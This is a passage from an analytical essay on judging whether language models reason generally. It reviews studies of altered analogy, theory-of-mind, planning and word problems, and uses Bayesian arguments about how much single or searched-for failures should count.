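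Others suspected that GPT-3 was relying on recall, since the internet is full of alphabets in their usual order. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in their *Response* (2023), placed a scrambled alphabet before each puzzle and told the solver to use it. GPT-3 then did much worse than people on nearly every type. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) had tried the same approach on many other tasks, such as adding in base 9 instead of base 10. Models mostly did better than chance on the unfamiliar versions but worse than on the familiar ones, which suggests that they use both general procedures and habits tied to the usual conditions.

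Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison using 28 scrambled alphabets, in which between two and 20 letters had moved, and alphabets of symbols such as % and &. They tested three OpenAI models and 263 people. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. The strange alphabets made little difference to people's scores, while the models' scores dropped sharply, especially with symbols. The contrast was weaker on harder puzzles, such as those that required carrying a change over from letters to numbers, where people got 35.8% and GPT-4 27.1%.

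Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that a scrambled alphabet adds a second task. They argue that the solver has to count to find each letter's position in the list, and language models are known to count badly. GPT-4 did about as well as a new group of people when it could write and run computer code, and significantly worse when it couldn't. It wrote the code itself to find the letters' positions, and usually gave a sound explanation of the rule. Its score was almost the same with a newly scrambled alphabet, so it had not simply seen the puzzles in training.

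Trouble with counting was known from other tasks, and the model recovered when it no longer had to count unaided, so this seems to meet both requirements. However, the version with code also usually wrote out a chain of thought, while the version without code was told to give only the answer. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from writing out the reasoning. Whether the improvement came from that or from help with counting, it weakens the inference from GPT-4's failures to a lack of analogical ability.

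Ten puzzles more directly support the explanation that GPT-4 failed because it had trouble counting. In each, the solver had to extend a sequence with a letter two places further on. GPT-4 got nine wrong, after assuming the gap was one place and not running code to check. It got the tenth right after using code to find the gap. Ten puzzles is a small sample, but the failures occurred where we would expect them if counting was the problem.

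Code didn't help with every kind of puzzle. GPT-4 failed all 20 puzzles that required repairing a sequence with one letter out of place, and 14 of the 20 that required sorting a sequence. Many of these answers were reasonable, though. Someone who sees *a d c b e* become *a b c d e* may conclude that the letters have been sorted, or that the second and fourth have changed places. In the repair puzzles, 16 of the 20 answers followed an alternative rule that also fitted the example. Across all the puzzles, 46% of GPT-4's errors were of this kind, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier data.

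Lewis and Mitchell rejected the counting explanation. A solver only has to understand what "next" and "previous" mean in the scrambled alphabet, and can see that *n* comes after *t* without knowing that *b* is the sixth letter. They had checked that the models understood this, and GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous one at least 97% of the time. They also complained that counting positions goes against the spirit of the puzzles, whose inventors wanted to keep arithmetic out of them.

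Millière and Rathkopf lean the other way, arguing that people must also keep track of how many steps to take through the alphabet, but can look back at the printed list as they go. This is plausible for puzzles with a gap of two, but less convincing for a gap of one, because GPT-4 could take a single step perfectly well when asked to. It did poorly when it had to find the rule, apply it and produce the answer without writing anything down. This looks more like a limit on computation than a weakness in counting, although showing this would require an experiment that added a chain of thought without code. The two sides also disagree about whether a new alphabet is an irrelevant change. Lewis and Mitchell think it leaves the steps to the answer unchanged, while Webb and colleagues think it adds one.

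Counting cannot explain everything that Lewis and Mitchell found. They also used a test from the 2023 study in which one cell is missing from a grid of digits. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, confirmed the 2023 results on these grids with an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, so the results were not peculiar to GPT-3. The missing cell had always been in the bottom right corner. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it, people's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 77.1%, while GPT-4's fell from 81.0% to 47.7%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in nine cases out of nine. Perhaps a system trained to continue text has trouble filling a gap in the middle of it. There is some independent reason to believe this, but it remains a guess until someone shows that the score recovers when the difficulty is removed, for instance by letting the model rewrite the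 grid before answering.

These GPT models are now outdated, and later results come from related tests. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025) tested two early reasoning models on similar number puzzles, with 100 in each version. When the range of possible values grew from 10 to 1,000, accuracy fell from 88% to 86% for o1 and from 86.6% to 81% for the smaller o3-mini. On arithmetic alone, it fell further, by 11.5 points for o1 and 20.6 for o3-mini. Larger numbers make arithmetic harder, so much of that drop may have nothing to do with analogy.

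*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) returned to letter strings in the ordinary alphabet, testing two small open models. After two worked examples, both models could mostly move the last letter of a string one place forward in the alphabet. Moving the first letter one place back was harder. One model, Gemma, got that letter right in only 23.6% of cases, although it was the only letter that had to change and Gemma always got the unchanged last letter right. This might reflect trouble stepping through a list, or just the fact that people nearly always write the alphabet forwards.

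### Right answers from wrong rules

In the letter-string puzzles, researchers mostly had to infer a model's rule from its answer. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 and versions of Claude and Gemini to state the rule as well. It used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that each concern a basic concept, such as inside and outside. The solver sees a few coloured grids change into other grids, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid.

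When the grids came as text, with digits standing for colours, o3 produced about as many correct grids as people did. But for about 27% of its correct grids, the rule it gave was wrong or missed the intended concept, compared with about 7% for people. Mitchell, who took part in the study, describes a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes. o3's rule ignored orientation and did not fit the examples, yet it happened to produce the correct grid. Gemini's rule relied on the numerical values of the colour codes, and it fitted the examples but produced a wrong grid.

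A rule based on colour codes isn't irrational, since the model received the codes as part of its input, while people saw only colours and couldn't be misled by codes. But the rule would fail if someone assigned the digits to different colours, which wouldn't matter to anyone who understood the puzzle. The 27% is therefore a better warning about how o3 would generalise than its score on the grids.

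When the same puzzles came as images, the models often failed in the opposite way. They stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid.

| Model | Stated the intended rule | Produced the correct grid | Smallest possible share of intended rules followed by a wrong grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.0% | 29.2% | 27% |
| Claude | 14.4% | 6.9% | 52% |
| Gemini | 23.5% | 5.8% | 75% |

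The last column is calculated from the other two. Gemini found the intended rule in 23.5% of the puzzles but produced a correct grid in only 5.8%, so in at least 17.7% it had the right rule and the wrong grid. That is at least three quarters of the puzzles whose rule it found. Mitchell attributes such failures to problems with vision, such as misjudging the size of a grid. Judging the size of a grid is clearly separate from understanding inside and outside, so the explanation meets the first requirement. Whether it meets the second is harder to assess. The models did much better with text, but the text also gave them the colour codes, which created a new way to get the right grid for the wrong reason.

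This assumes that the stated rules were related to how the models made the grids. Mitchell reports that a model's rule almost always matched the grid it produced, even when both were wrong. That is fairly good evidence for the assumption, although a model could make a grid one way and then state a different rule that fits it. Newer models score higher on puzzles of this type, but better scores alone don't show that their rules have improved.

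### Evidence from inside the model

Millière and Rathkopf regard looking inside a model as the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure. In a common method, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether a letter moves forward or back, and copy some internal values from the first run into the second. If the second answer then shifts towards the first prompt's rule, the copied values probably help to represent that rule.

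Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe a three-stage mechanism made up of attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. Heads in the early layers replace tokens with abstract variables based on how the tokens relate to one another. Heads in the middle layers continue the pattern using those variables. Later heads look up which token the predicted variable stands for. A model that handled the apple problem this way would treat the child's name as a placeholder, as a general procedure requires. Webb, a party to the letter-string dispute, co-wrote the paper, but others can repeat the analysis on open models. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* applied a similar analysis to letter strings.

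That later analysis included only prompts that the model had answered correctly, so it can help explain the model's successes but not its failures. To explain the failures, researchers would need to compare failed runs with successful ones. If the abstract stages worked normally in both and only the final lookup went wrong in the failed runs, the failure would be a slip in carrying out a sound procedure. If the abstract stages were missing from the failed runs, the critic's explanation would be much more plausible.

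Millière and Rathkopf point out that researchers can decode a feature or circuit from a large network even when it contributes hardly anything to the network's behaviour, and they warn against projecting human ideas onto such findings. The work on letter strings also used small open models, whose workings may differ from those of larger systems. OpenAI has never released the weights of GPT-4, so outsiders cannot examine its internals to find out whether counting was the problem.

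## When a change to a question is trivial, and for whom

Changing the name in the apple problem looks trivial because a reader sees at once that the sum stays the same. Some other changes look just as trivial but make the question harder to answer. A failure after one of these is weaker evidence that the model isn't using a general procedure.

### Five kinds of change

In the original problem, Maya picks 14 apples on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday, gives 9 to a neighbour and has 33 left. The table shows five ways to change it.

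| Change | Example | Correct answer | What a general procedure should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names or wording | Priyanka picks the apples and "hands 9 to the woman next door" | 33 | Take the same steps to the same answer |
| New numbers | Maya picks 15 apples on Monday | 36 | Take the same steps with the new number |
| Idle clause | "Maya's ladder is 6 years old" | 33 | Leave the ladder out |
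| Arbitrary words | Maya "florps" 14 "wugs" on Monday and later "zibs" 9 | 33 | Look up what the words mean, then take the same steps |
| Small edit that changes the answer | Maya gets 9 apples from a neighbour | 51 | Add 9 where it used to subtract 9 |

The version with arbitrary words needs definitions, because nobody could otherwise know that florping adds to Maya's store and zibbing reduces it.

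Getting apples from the neighbour is the only relevant change here. It tests whether a system detects a difference that matters. Making this kind of change to a famous question produces an altered puzzle.

### Three conditions for a fair test

When a model solves a question but fails after an irrelevant change to it, the failure is good evidence that the model isn't using a general procedure if the change meets three conditions. The correct answer, or the steps that lead to it, must stay the same. The new question must be no harder for the model being tested. And the new wording must not allow a second reasonable reading.

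Anyone can work the problem to check whether the steps stayed the same, but it is easier to miss that the new wording allows a second reading. For example, if Maya "shares 9 apples with" a neighbour, she may have kept some of the nine, so 33 is no longer the only sensible answer.

It is hardest to decide whether a change is trivial when it also affects the question's difficulty. If Maya picks 14,387 apples on Monday and gives away 9,658, the steps are the same as before and the answer is 33,503. But there are more digits to carry, and most people would want a pencil. A model that has to answer without a chain of thought is like a person working without one.

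Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, argues that one failure can outweigh many successes. In his example, a machine answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly, then fails completely on 213 × 261. He argues that it would be silly to award it 99%, because the failure suggests that it memorised the small products and never learned to multiply. He is right that an average can hide this, but plenty of people who can multiply would also get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads. The wrong answer itself could help distinguish a slip from memorisation. The product is 55,593, so an answer of 55,493 would suggest a mistake in carrying, while 25 would suggest a stored answer.

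An extra inference can make a question harder even when the numbers stay the same. Suppose Maya gives her neighbour "one apple for each player a baseball team has on the field". The answer is still 33. An American reader would hardly notice the change, but someone who has never watched baseball can't solve the problem.

Millière and Rathkopf conclude from cases like this that whether a demand is trivial depends on the system. They ask whether the failure comes from the parts that produce the system's successes or from something else. The reader who doesn't know baseball can still add and subtract, but fails because they lack knowledge that the original problem didn't require. The source of a language model's failure is hard to establish directly because the model's parts are mostly unmapped. An experimenter can at least test the extra demand separately, by asking the model how many players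 a baseball team has on the field.

### When an idle clause seems to matter

Suppose we add to the problem that three of Tuesday's apples were bruised. The intended answer is still 33, since bruised apples still count. But a reader may wonder why the bruises were mentioned, decide that Maya must have thrown those apples away, and answer 30.

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation interpret what others tell them on the assumption that it is relevant. School problems encourage this assumption, because nearly every number in them is needed for the answer. Around 1980, French researchers told primary-school children that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children combined the numbers and gave an age. The problem has no right answer, so it isn't quite a test of whether children can ignore an irrelevant clause in a solvable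 problem, but it shows how strongly they expect the numbers to matter.

A model trained on conversations and school problems could easily acquire the same expectation. Song and colleagues list irrelevant information among the things that disrupt models' reasoning and group the effect with cognitive biases. That may be too harsh in the case of the bruised apples, because a model that answers 30 may have misread what the questioner meant and reasoned correctly from there.

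The ladder's age is a better test because it doesn't affect the number of apples on any sensible reading. A model that answers 27 has subtracted 6 just because that number appeared in the question. If an experimenter adds to the bruised-apple question that Maya kept them all, and the model then answers 33, it had probably misread the original question. The same doubts about interpretation apply to the clauses meant to be irrelevant in GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 set of varied school math problems from researchers at Apple.

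### The popcorn bag and the glass chest

The best-known dispute about whether a change was trivial concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and know. Psychologists often test it with false-belief tasks. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, so after reading the label she should believe it contains chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. When John returns, he should look for the cat in the basket.

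In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave such stories to several language models. GPT-3.5, which did best, assigned a probability of 99% to "chocolate" as Sam's belief and 98% to "basket" as John's. According to Ullman, Kosinski concluded that models could now do about as well as nine-year-olds.

Ullman then altered the stories. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. When Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself, it gave 87%. Ullman concluded that the model had probably not learned anything like theory of mind.

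He called these alterations trivial, but they are relevant to the question because they make the familiar answer wrong. GPT-3.5 still gave that answer, as one would expect if it was relying on recall. The new stories differ in whether they are also harder or more ambiguous than the originals. In one, Sam can't read and can't see inside the bag, so she has no reason to believe anything about its contents. The model had to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", which left it no way to say so. By contrast, the question of where Mark thinks the cat is after he has moved it himself is very clear. Answering it doesn't require thinking about glass or lines of sight, yet GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket.

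Ullman also found a purer example by accident. He had asked what Sam, who is delighted to find the transparent bag, loves eating, and an early version of his paper reported that the model wrongly rated "chocolate" more likely. He later traced this to a double space in the prompt, which raised the probability of "chocolate" from 36% to 53%. An extra space adds no inference or ambiguity, so the shift is a real failure of invariance. But the shift is modest, and it reversed the answer only because "chocolate" already had a substantial probability.

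Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which models went wrong with transparent containers. In their stories, a character is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the question is which of the two she loves eating. They ran each of 14 scenarios 20 times. GPT-4 was right only 20% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was evidently following the label.

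The researchers then added one clause at a time. Saying that anyone could see inside the container made no difference. Saying that Anna looked at it after reading the label raised GPT-4's accuracy to 40%, and saying that she also recognised what was inside raised it to 90%. Accuracy was only 27% when she recognised what the label said and 56% when she "visualized" the contents, so a longer story or a mention of Anna's mind doesn't fully explain the improvement. GPT-4 seems to have failed to infer that someone who looks at ice cream knows it is ice cream.

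That inference makes the transparent version harder for GPT-4 than the opaque one, so the change was not trivial for this model. But the added difficulty is a poor excuse for failing a test of theory of mind, because working out what people know from what they can see is a large part of theory of mind. The added clause did that part for the model. Pi and colleagues argue that GPT-4 did more than match patterns but less than a person with a robust theory of mind would. This seems right to me only in the sense that the model could use a stated belief better than it could infer one.

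People find some of these stories hard too. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) reports that only five of 51 people made a mistake on ordinary false-belief stories. Another 757 people were given altered stories in Ullman's style. The GPT models did poorly on these, as before, but people also failed on half of the alterations, so the assumption that the changes were trivial for humans was wrong in those cases. Strachan and colleagues could not tell whether people had stuck to the familiar script or had overlooked the transparency.

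Newer models do much better on most of the alterations. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote two new stories for each of seven alterations, in case the originals were in the training data. The last column below shows the average score of four reasoning models: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. Partly correct answers earned half marks.

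| Alteration | GPT-3.5's probability for the familiar answer (Ullman) | Average score of four reasoning models (de Haan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 94% |
| Sam can't read the label | 98% | 81% |
| A trusted friend has told Sam what is inside | 97% | 94% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% | 88% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 13% |
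| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0% |
| Mark has told John about the move | 97% | 100% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | Not tested |

The remaining failures are striking, even with only two stories per alteration. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while he is away. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest, although the flower would be in plain view when he came in. de Haan and colleagues reply that the change is trivial only for someone who pictures the scene, whereas a model would have to work the scene out in words. But the same models had little trouble with a transparent bag, which weakens this explanation. Familiarity with the cat-and-basket story explains the failures at least as well. The question may also be less clear than intended, because someone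 could reasonably say that Adu will look first where he left the flower and then notice it on the suitcase.

Other recent tests give mixed results. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of a different set of false-belief tasks and people on about 55%. A LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reran part of a 2023 test that asks about the same conversation in several formats, such as what Linda believes and which speakers know a certain fact. When a conversation counted as correct only if every answer about it was right, GPT-5.5 got 67.4%, up from GPT-4's 12.3% in 2023 but below the 87.5% for people. Some of the gap between GPT-5.5 and people comes from flawed items. In one conversation, Collin greets Nina by the name of Elena, who had heard his story earlier, and the official answer doesn't account for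 the possibility that he has confused the two.

Even adding containers to a story can affect people's answers about it. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Alice leaves a violin in one of four containers and her sister moves it to another. People's answers gave the original container only 59% to 71%. GPT-5 predicted that they would give it 80% to 85%, and its reasoning often cited, from memory, studies that typically used two containers.

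### Planning puzzles in disguise

Planning puzzles make it easier to change the words without changing the logic. In Blocksworld, the solver plans how an arm can turn one arrangement of stacks into another by moving one block at a time. Formal rules state what must be true before each action and what becomes true after it. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced the meaningful names in these rules, such as the action "unstack", with names unrelated to blocks. Any plan that solved the original puzzle still worked once its names were translated.

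Early language models did badly on the original problems and failed almost completely on the disguised versions. Critics concluded that the models had relied on familiar words and could not plan. The original problems were small, with at most five blocks in a widely used set.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) repeated the comparison with 360 new and much harder tasks from eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They replaced every name with a random string and used a program to check each plan. An updated version of the paper adds Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026.

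| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 | 0% |

On the 45 Blocksworld tasks alone, the number solved fell from 19 to 3 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 21 to 12 for GPT-5, but rose from 35 to 39 for Gemini 3 Pro. The old conclusion that language models fail once the words lose their meaning is out of date for the best models, although the names still made a considerable difference for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.

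The disguise keeps the steps the same and adds no ambiguity, since the rules are formal. But it makes the tasks harder for a language model. Names such as "truck" and "drive" indicate which things go together, and a random string usually takes up more tokens than a word. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer chains of thought on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so it may have failed some of them only because it ran out of tokens.

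People rely on meaningful words too. In Peter Wason's card task, they find it much easier to check whether drinkers are old enough than to check a rule of the same form about letters and numbers. But scrambling the alphabet barely affected people's scores on the simplest letter-string puzzles, so this reliance varies with the task. Corrêa and colleagues compared the models with planning programs, which ignore the meaning of names. People solving small Blocksworld puzzles with random strings for names would be a fairer comparison for judging whether a drop like GPT-5's is unusual.

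The opposite concern is that the disguise hid too little. Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought show that it often recognised Blocksworld and three other domains from their structure, which could have let it recall a known strategy. It never identified the remaining four. If the model had relied mainly on recall, its performance should have dropped much further in those four domains, but it lost seven tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. This is good evidence against recall as the main explanation, although a model can recognise a domain without writing that down.

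### How new a variant has to be

Grzankowski and colleagues contrast a false-belief story in which only the names are new with one that has a substantially different scenario and characters with different beliefs. They leave open how much novelty a fair test needs.

The more tests researchers publish, the more novel a new test has to be. Ullman declined to provide a program that generates variants, because developers could train a model on its output until the model had covered the likely cases. The model would then pass without anyone knowing what it had learned. He apologised in a footnote that the examples in his paper had probably already caused this problem.

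How new a variant must be depends on which alternative to reasoning it is meant to rule out. New numbers are enough to rule out a stored answer to the apple problem, but not a stored template, with blanks for the numbers, that fits any story about picking fruit and giving some away. To rule out that template, one could ask about a water tank that takes in 14 litres in the first hour and twice as many in the second, then leaks 9. If the model might have a template for tanks too, the test needs a structure that the model is unlikely to have encountered in any setting.

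How much a new problem should differ from a familiar one depends on whether we want to learn from a model's success or its failure. If a model solves the problem about Priyanka, this shows little, because a template would have been enough. If it solves Maya's problem but repeatedly fails Priyanka's, the failure is informative, because the new problem is hardly any harder. Success on a very unfamiliar problem is impressive, but failure there could have many causes besides the lack of a general procedure.

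## What a single reproducible failure shows

Suppose someone gives a model the Priyanka problem a hundred times and it answers 19 every time. Unlucky sampling can't explain that, so the model has a stable fault with this wording. What we can conclude about the model's arithmetic from this fault depends on what people had claimed the model could do.

### Always, generally or ever

A single wrong answer refutes the claim that the model always solves such problems. It barely weakens the claim that the model generally solves them, because a model that fails on one wording in a thousand still succeeds on the other 999. The model's success with Maya still supports the claim that it can solve such problems, unless that success came from recall.

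A hospital that wants a model to calculate doses needs it to be right very nearly always, and should worry about the Priyanka fault even if it is the only one. But hardly anyone in the dispute about reasoning defends a standard of perfect reliability, since no person would meet it either. To draw a conclusion about reasoning from the failure, a critic has to argue that the failure makes it less likely that the model uses a general procedure.

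### Gwern's principle

After experimenting extensively with GPT-3, the writer Gwern Branwen concluded that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence" (Gwern, 2020). When GPT-3 seemed to fail, Branwen had nearly always found a prompt and settings that worked. An answer depends on the prompt and settings as well as the model, so a wrong answer may only show that this combination didn't work.

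One such setting is the temperature, which controls how randomly the program picks tokens. At zero, it always picks the most likely token. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* points out that a wrong answer will then recur on every run, even if the model would almost always be right when the program sampled several answers and ranked them. The commenter adds that some widely shared GPT-3 failures were of this kind.

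Failures across many prompts can be good evidence that a model lacks an ability, even though the principle, taken literally, makes this impossible to prove. There is no end to the prompts one could try, so a defender can always say that nobody has found the right one yet. But proof is too much to ask for. Someone who looks in one drawer and doesn't find her keys has learned little about whether they are in the flat. If she has emptied every drawer and looked under the furniture, she can be fairly sure they aren't there, although she hasn't proved it. Similarly, if prompts that fixed a model's failures on many other tasks all fail on this one, the ability is probably missing.

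### How far one failure should move an estimate

We can use Bayes' theorem to work out how much a failure should count. Suppose a model has done well on school word problems, either because it has a general procedure for them or because it relies on something narrower, such as recall. Before the test, we think there is an 80% chance that it has the general procedure. We also expect that a model with the procedure would fail a newly worded problem 5% of the time, and a model without it 60% of the time. These numbers are invented but not unreasonable.

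The model fails. The failure was 12 times as probable without a general procedure as with one (0.6 ÷ 0.05), and this figure is the likelihood ratio. The new odds are:

4 × (0.05 ÷ 0.6) = 1/3

Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%. One failure has taken us from fairly confident that the model has a general procedure to fairly confident that it doesn't, so dismissing single failures as anecdotes would be wrong.

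Suppose researchers also find that the name Priyanka disrupts the model's work on unrelated tasks. This is independent evidence of an auxiliary factor, which might make even a model with a general procedure fail half the time. The odds that the model has a general procedure become 4 × (0.5 ÷ 0.6), or about 3.3 to 1, so the failure lowers the probability only from 80% to 77%. The name should also disrupt a model without a general procedure. If that model's chance of failing rises from 60% to 80%, the probability of a general procedure is 71%, still far above 25%.

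Much of the disagreement about such failures is therefore about how likely a system with a general procedure would be to fail in the same place. A critic who puts the chance at 5% and a defender who puts it at 50% can agree on everything the model did and still reach opposite conclusions. Without independent evidence that some factor other than reasoning could cause the failure, the defender could choose 50% simply because it supports his conclusion.

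### Twenty failures on one wording

The likelihood ratio can be applied again for each new failure only if the failures are independent. If they were, two failures would bring the probability of a general procedure below 3%, and twenty would make it practically zero. But once a model has failed several times on one wording, it will almost certainly fail on that wording again whether or not it has a general procedure, so another failure adds almost no evidence. Similarly, if a pupil believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and his teacher asks him twenty times, he will give the same wrong answer each time, and the teacher will have learned of only one gap in his knowledge.

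Repeated failure rules out a random slip. If a model got 5% of its answers wrong at random, the chance of twenty wrong answers in a row would be about 1 in 10²⁶. A reproducible failure is also easier to investigate, because an experimenter can change one word at a time and see which change restores the right answer.

Testing a model on only one version of a problem can give a misleading result. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) told models how many brothers and sisters a girl called Alice has, then asked how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. The researchers gave GPT-4 four versions of the problem, repeating each 60 times with every style of prompt. GPT-4 was almost never right when Alice had four sisters and one brother, but almost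 always right when she had four brothers and one sister.

Someone who ran only the version with four sisters 60 times could have reported all or nearly all failures, while someone who ran only the other version could have reported all or nearly all successes. Neither would have had much more evidence than a single test item provides. At the temperature used, 0.1, the model mostly repeated its most likely answer, although the researchers found the same overall pattern at other settings.

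The difference in GPT-4's performance between the versions is evidence against the idea that it was using a general procedure, since adding one to the number of sisters works equally well for one sister or four. The versions also differ in whether the brothers or the sisters come first, so the numbers may not have caused the difference, but the order shouldn't matter to a general procedure either. The arithmetic wasn't too hard, since the models did well when asked how many girls there were in total, which has the same answer.

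Even so, an earlier version of the paper, *Alice in Wonderland* (2024), calls the models' reasoning fragile. It declines to infer an "entire absence of reasoning" because the stronger models mostly reached their correct answers by correct steps.

Newer models soon did better on the original problem, but the improvement was hard to interpret. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a month after the problem became public, solved all four versions almost every time. But it did badly on a similar problem involving both Alice and Bob, which the researchers had not yet published when the model came out. They produced the same pattern by training a small Llama model on the original problem, so Claude may well have seen that problem in training.

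Reasoning models did better on this problem but were still unreliable. On a version about friends, Nezhurina and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was right 58.8% of the time and o1-mini 52.9%, and that their accuracy varied widely between wordings. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did much better and varied less, though the researchers couldn't exclude contamination. On a harder version about colleagues, changing a single number still moved o1-preview's accuracy from below 60% to above 80%. *OpenThoughts* (2025) also reports strong swings in models trained on larger models' chains of thought. It finds, however, that medium-sized reasoning models clearly outperformed the largest conventional models. All these systems are now more than a year old.

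### Failures that people went looking for

A system that is right 99.9% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 independent tries (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). People send chatbots enormous numbers of questions, and the answers they share tend to be ridiculous. So a failure shared on social media is weaker evidence than a failure on an item chosen at random.

The earlier calculation shows how much weaker the evidence is when a critic searches for a failure. Suppose he tries 100 independent items and reports only that the model failed on at least one. A model with a general procedure that fails 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of failing at least once, and a model without one is almost certain to. The likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, so the probability that the model has a general procedure stays at 80%. The same failure on a randomly chosen item lowered it to 25%. To judge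 a striking failure, a reader therefore needs to know how many items the critic tried and how many the model got right.

Some benchmarks openly select for failures. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that hide an impossible premise among numbers and practical details, such as buying umbrellas today to keep off yesterday's rain. A strong model attempted each candidate. If it spotted the problem too easily, another model rewrote the request to hide the problem better, and the final set included only requests that had exposed a failure. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and the worst, MiniMax-M2.7, 8.8%. As Wu and colleagues say, these figures do not estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use.

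They also report that models often showed the relevant knowledge when asked without the distracting task, and conclude that the failure is one of "elicitation, not competence". This is Gwern's principle again, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The follow-up used cases where the model had already mentioned the problem and then carried on regardless, so we would expect it to have the knowledge. Removing the task also meant that the follow-up couldn't test whether the model would act on what it knew while busy with something else.

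### Walking to the car wash

The question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away also began as a failure someone went looking for. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that a user of the social network Mastodon asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, which all recommended walking, and the post spread widely. Opper tested 53 models ten times each, and 33 recommended walking every time, while GPT-5 correctly recommended driving in seven of its ten runs, according to *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026).

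A single try made GLM-4.7 look worse than it was and Perplexity's Sonar look better. GLM-4.7 failed at first, then succeeded in six of the ten repeats. Sonar first gave the right answer, but only because it argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the repeats it used the same argument but recommended walking every time. Sonar's first answer is a problem for the other half of Gwern's principle, because it was correct without showing that the model had noticed the car needed to be at the car wash.

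Ten failures in ten tries don't establish Wunderlich's claim that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that always failed. A model that is right 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, and a different prompt may change the result completely. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly recommended driving in 100 of 100 tries with a short prompt that imposed a fixed structure on its reasoning. With the same structure inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, the model was right in none of 20 tries with one and six of 20 with the other. Anyone who tested only the short prompt, or only the longer one that always failed, would have seen consistent results that didn't hold for the other prompts.

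GPT-5's seven out of ten isn't directly comparable to the 71.5% of people who chose to drive, because Opper asked one model ten times and 10,000 people once each. Seven successes in ten tries are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The human figure doesn't mean that a typical person would get the question right seven times in ten. Probably most people would say "drive" every time, and a minority would misread the question or tap a button without thinking.

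Finding out whether the car wash failure was an isolated oddity requires other questions with the same structure. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, as they stood in July 2026, on 100 everyday choices that each depend on an unstated requirement. The models chose correctly 73% of the time when something had to be present at the destination, as the car does at the car wash, and 92% to 100% of the time for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

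So the viral question exposed a real but fairly narrow weakness, which persisted after the publicity. Nobody could have known this from the question alone, because the failure was equally compatible with a much wider weakness and with a problem with that particular wording.

### Failures that are surprising

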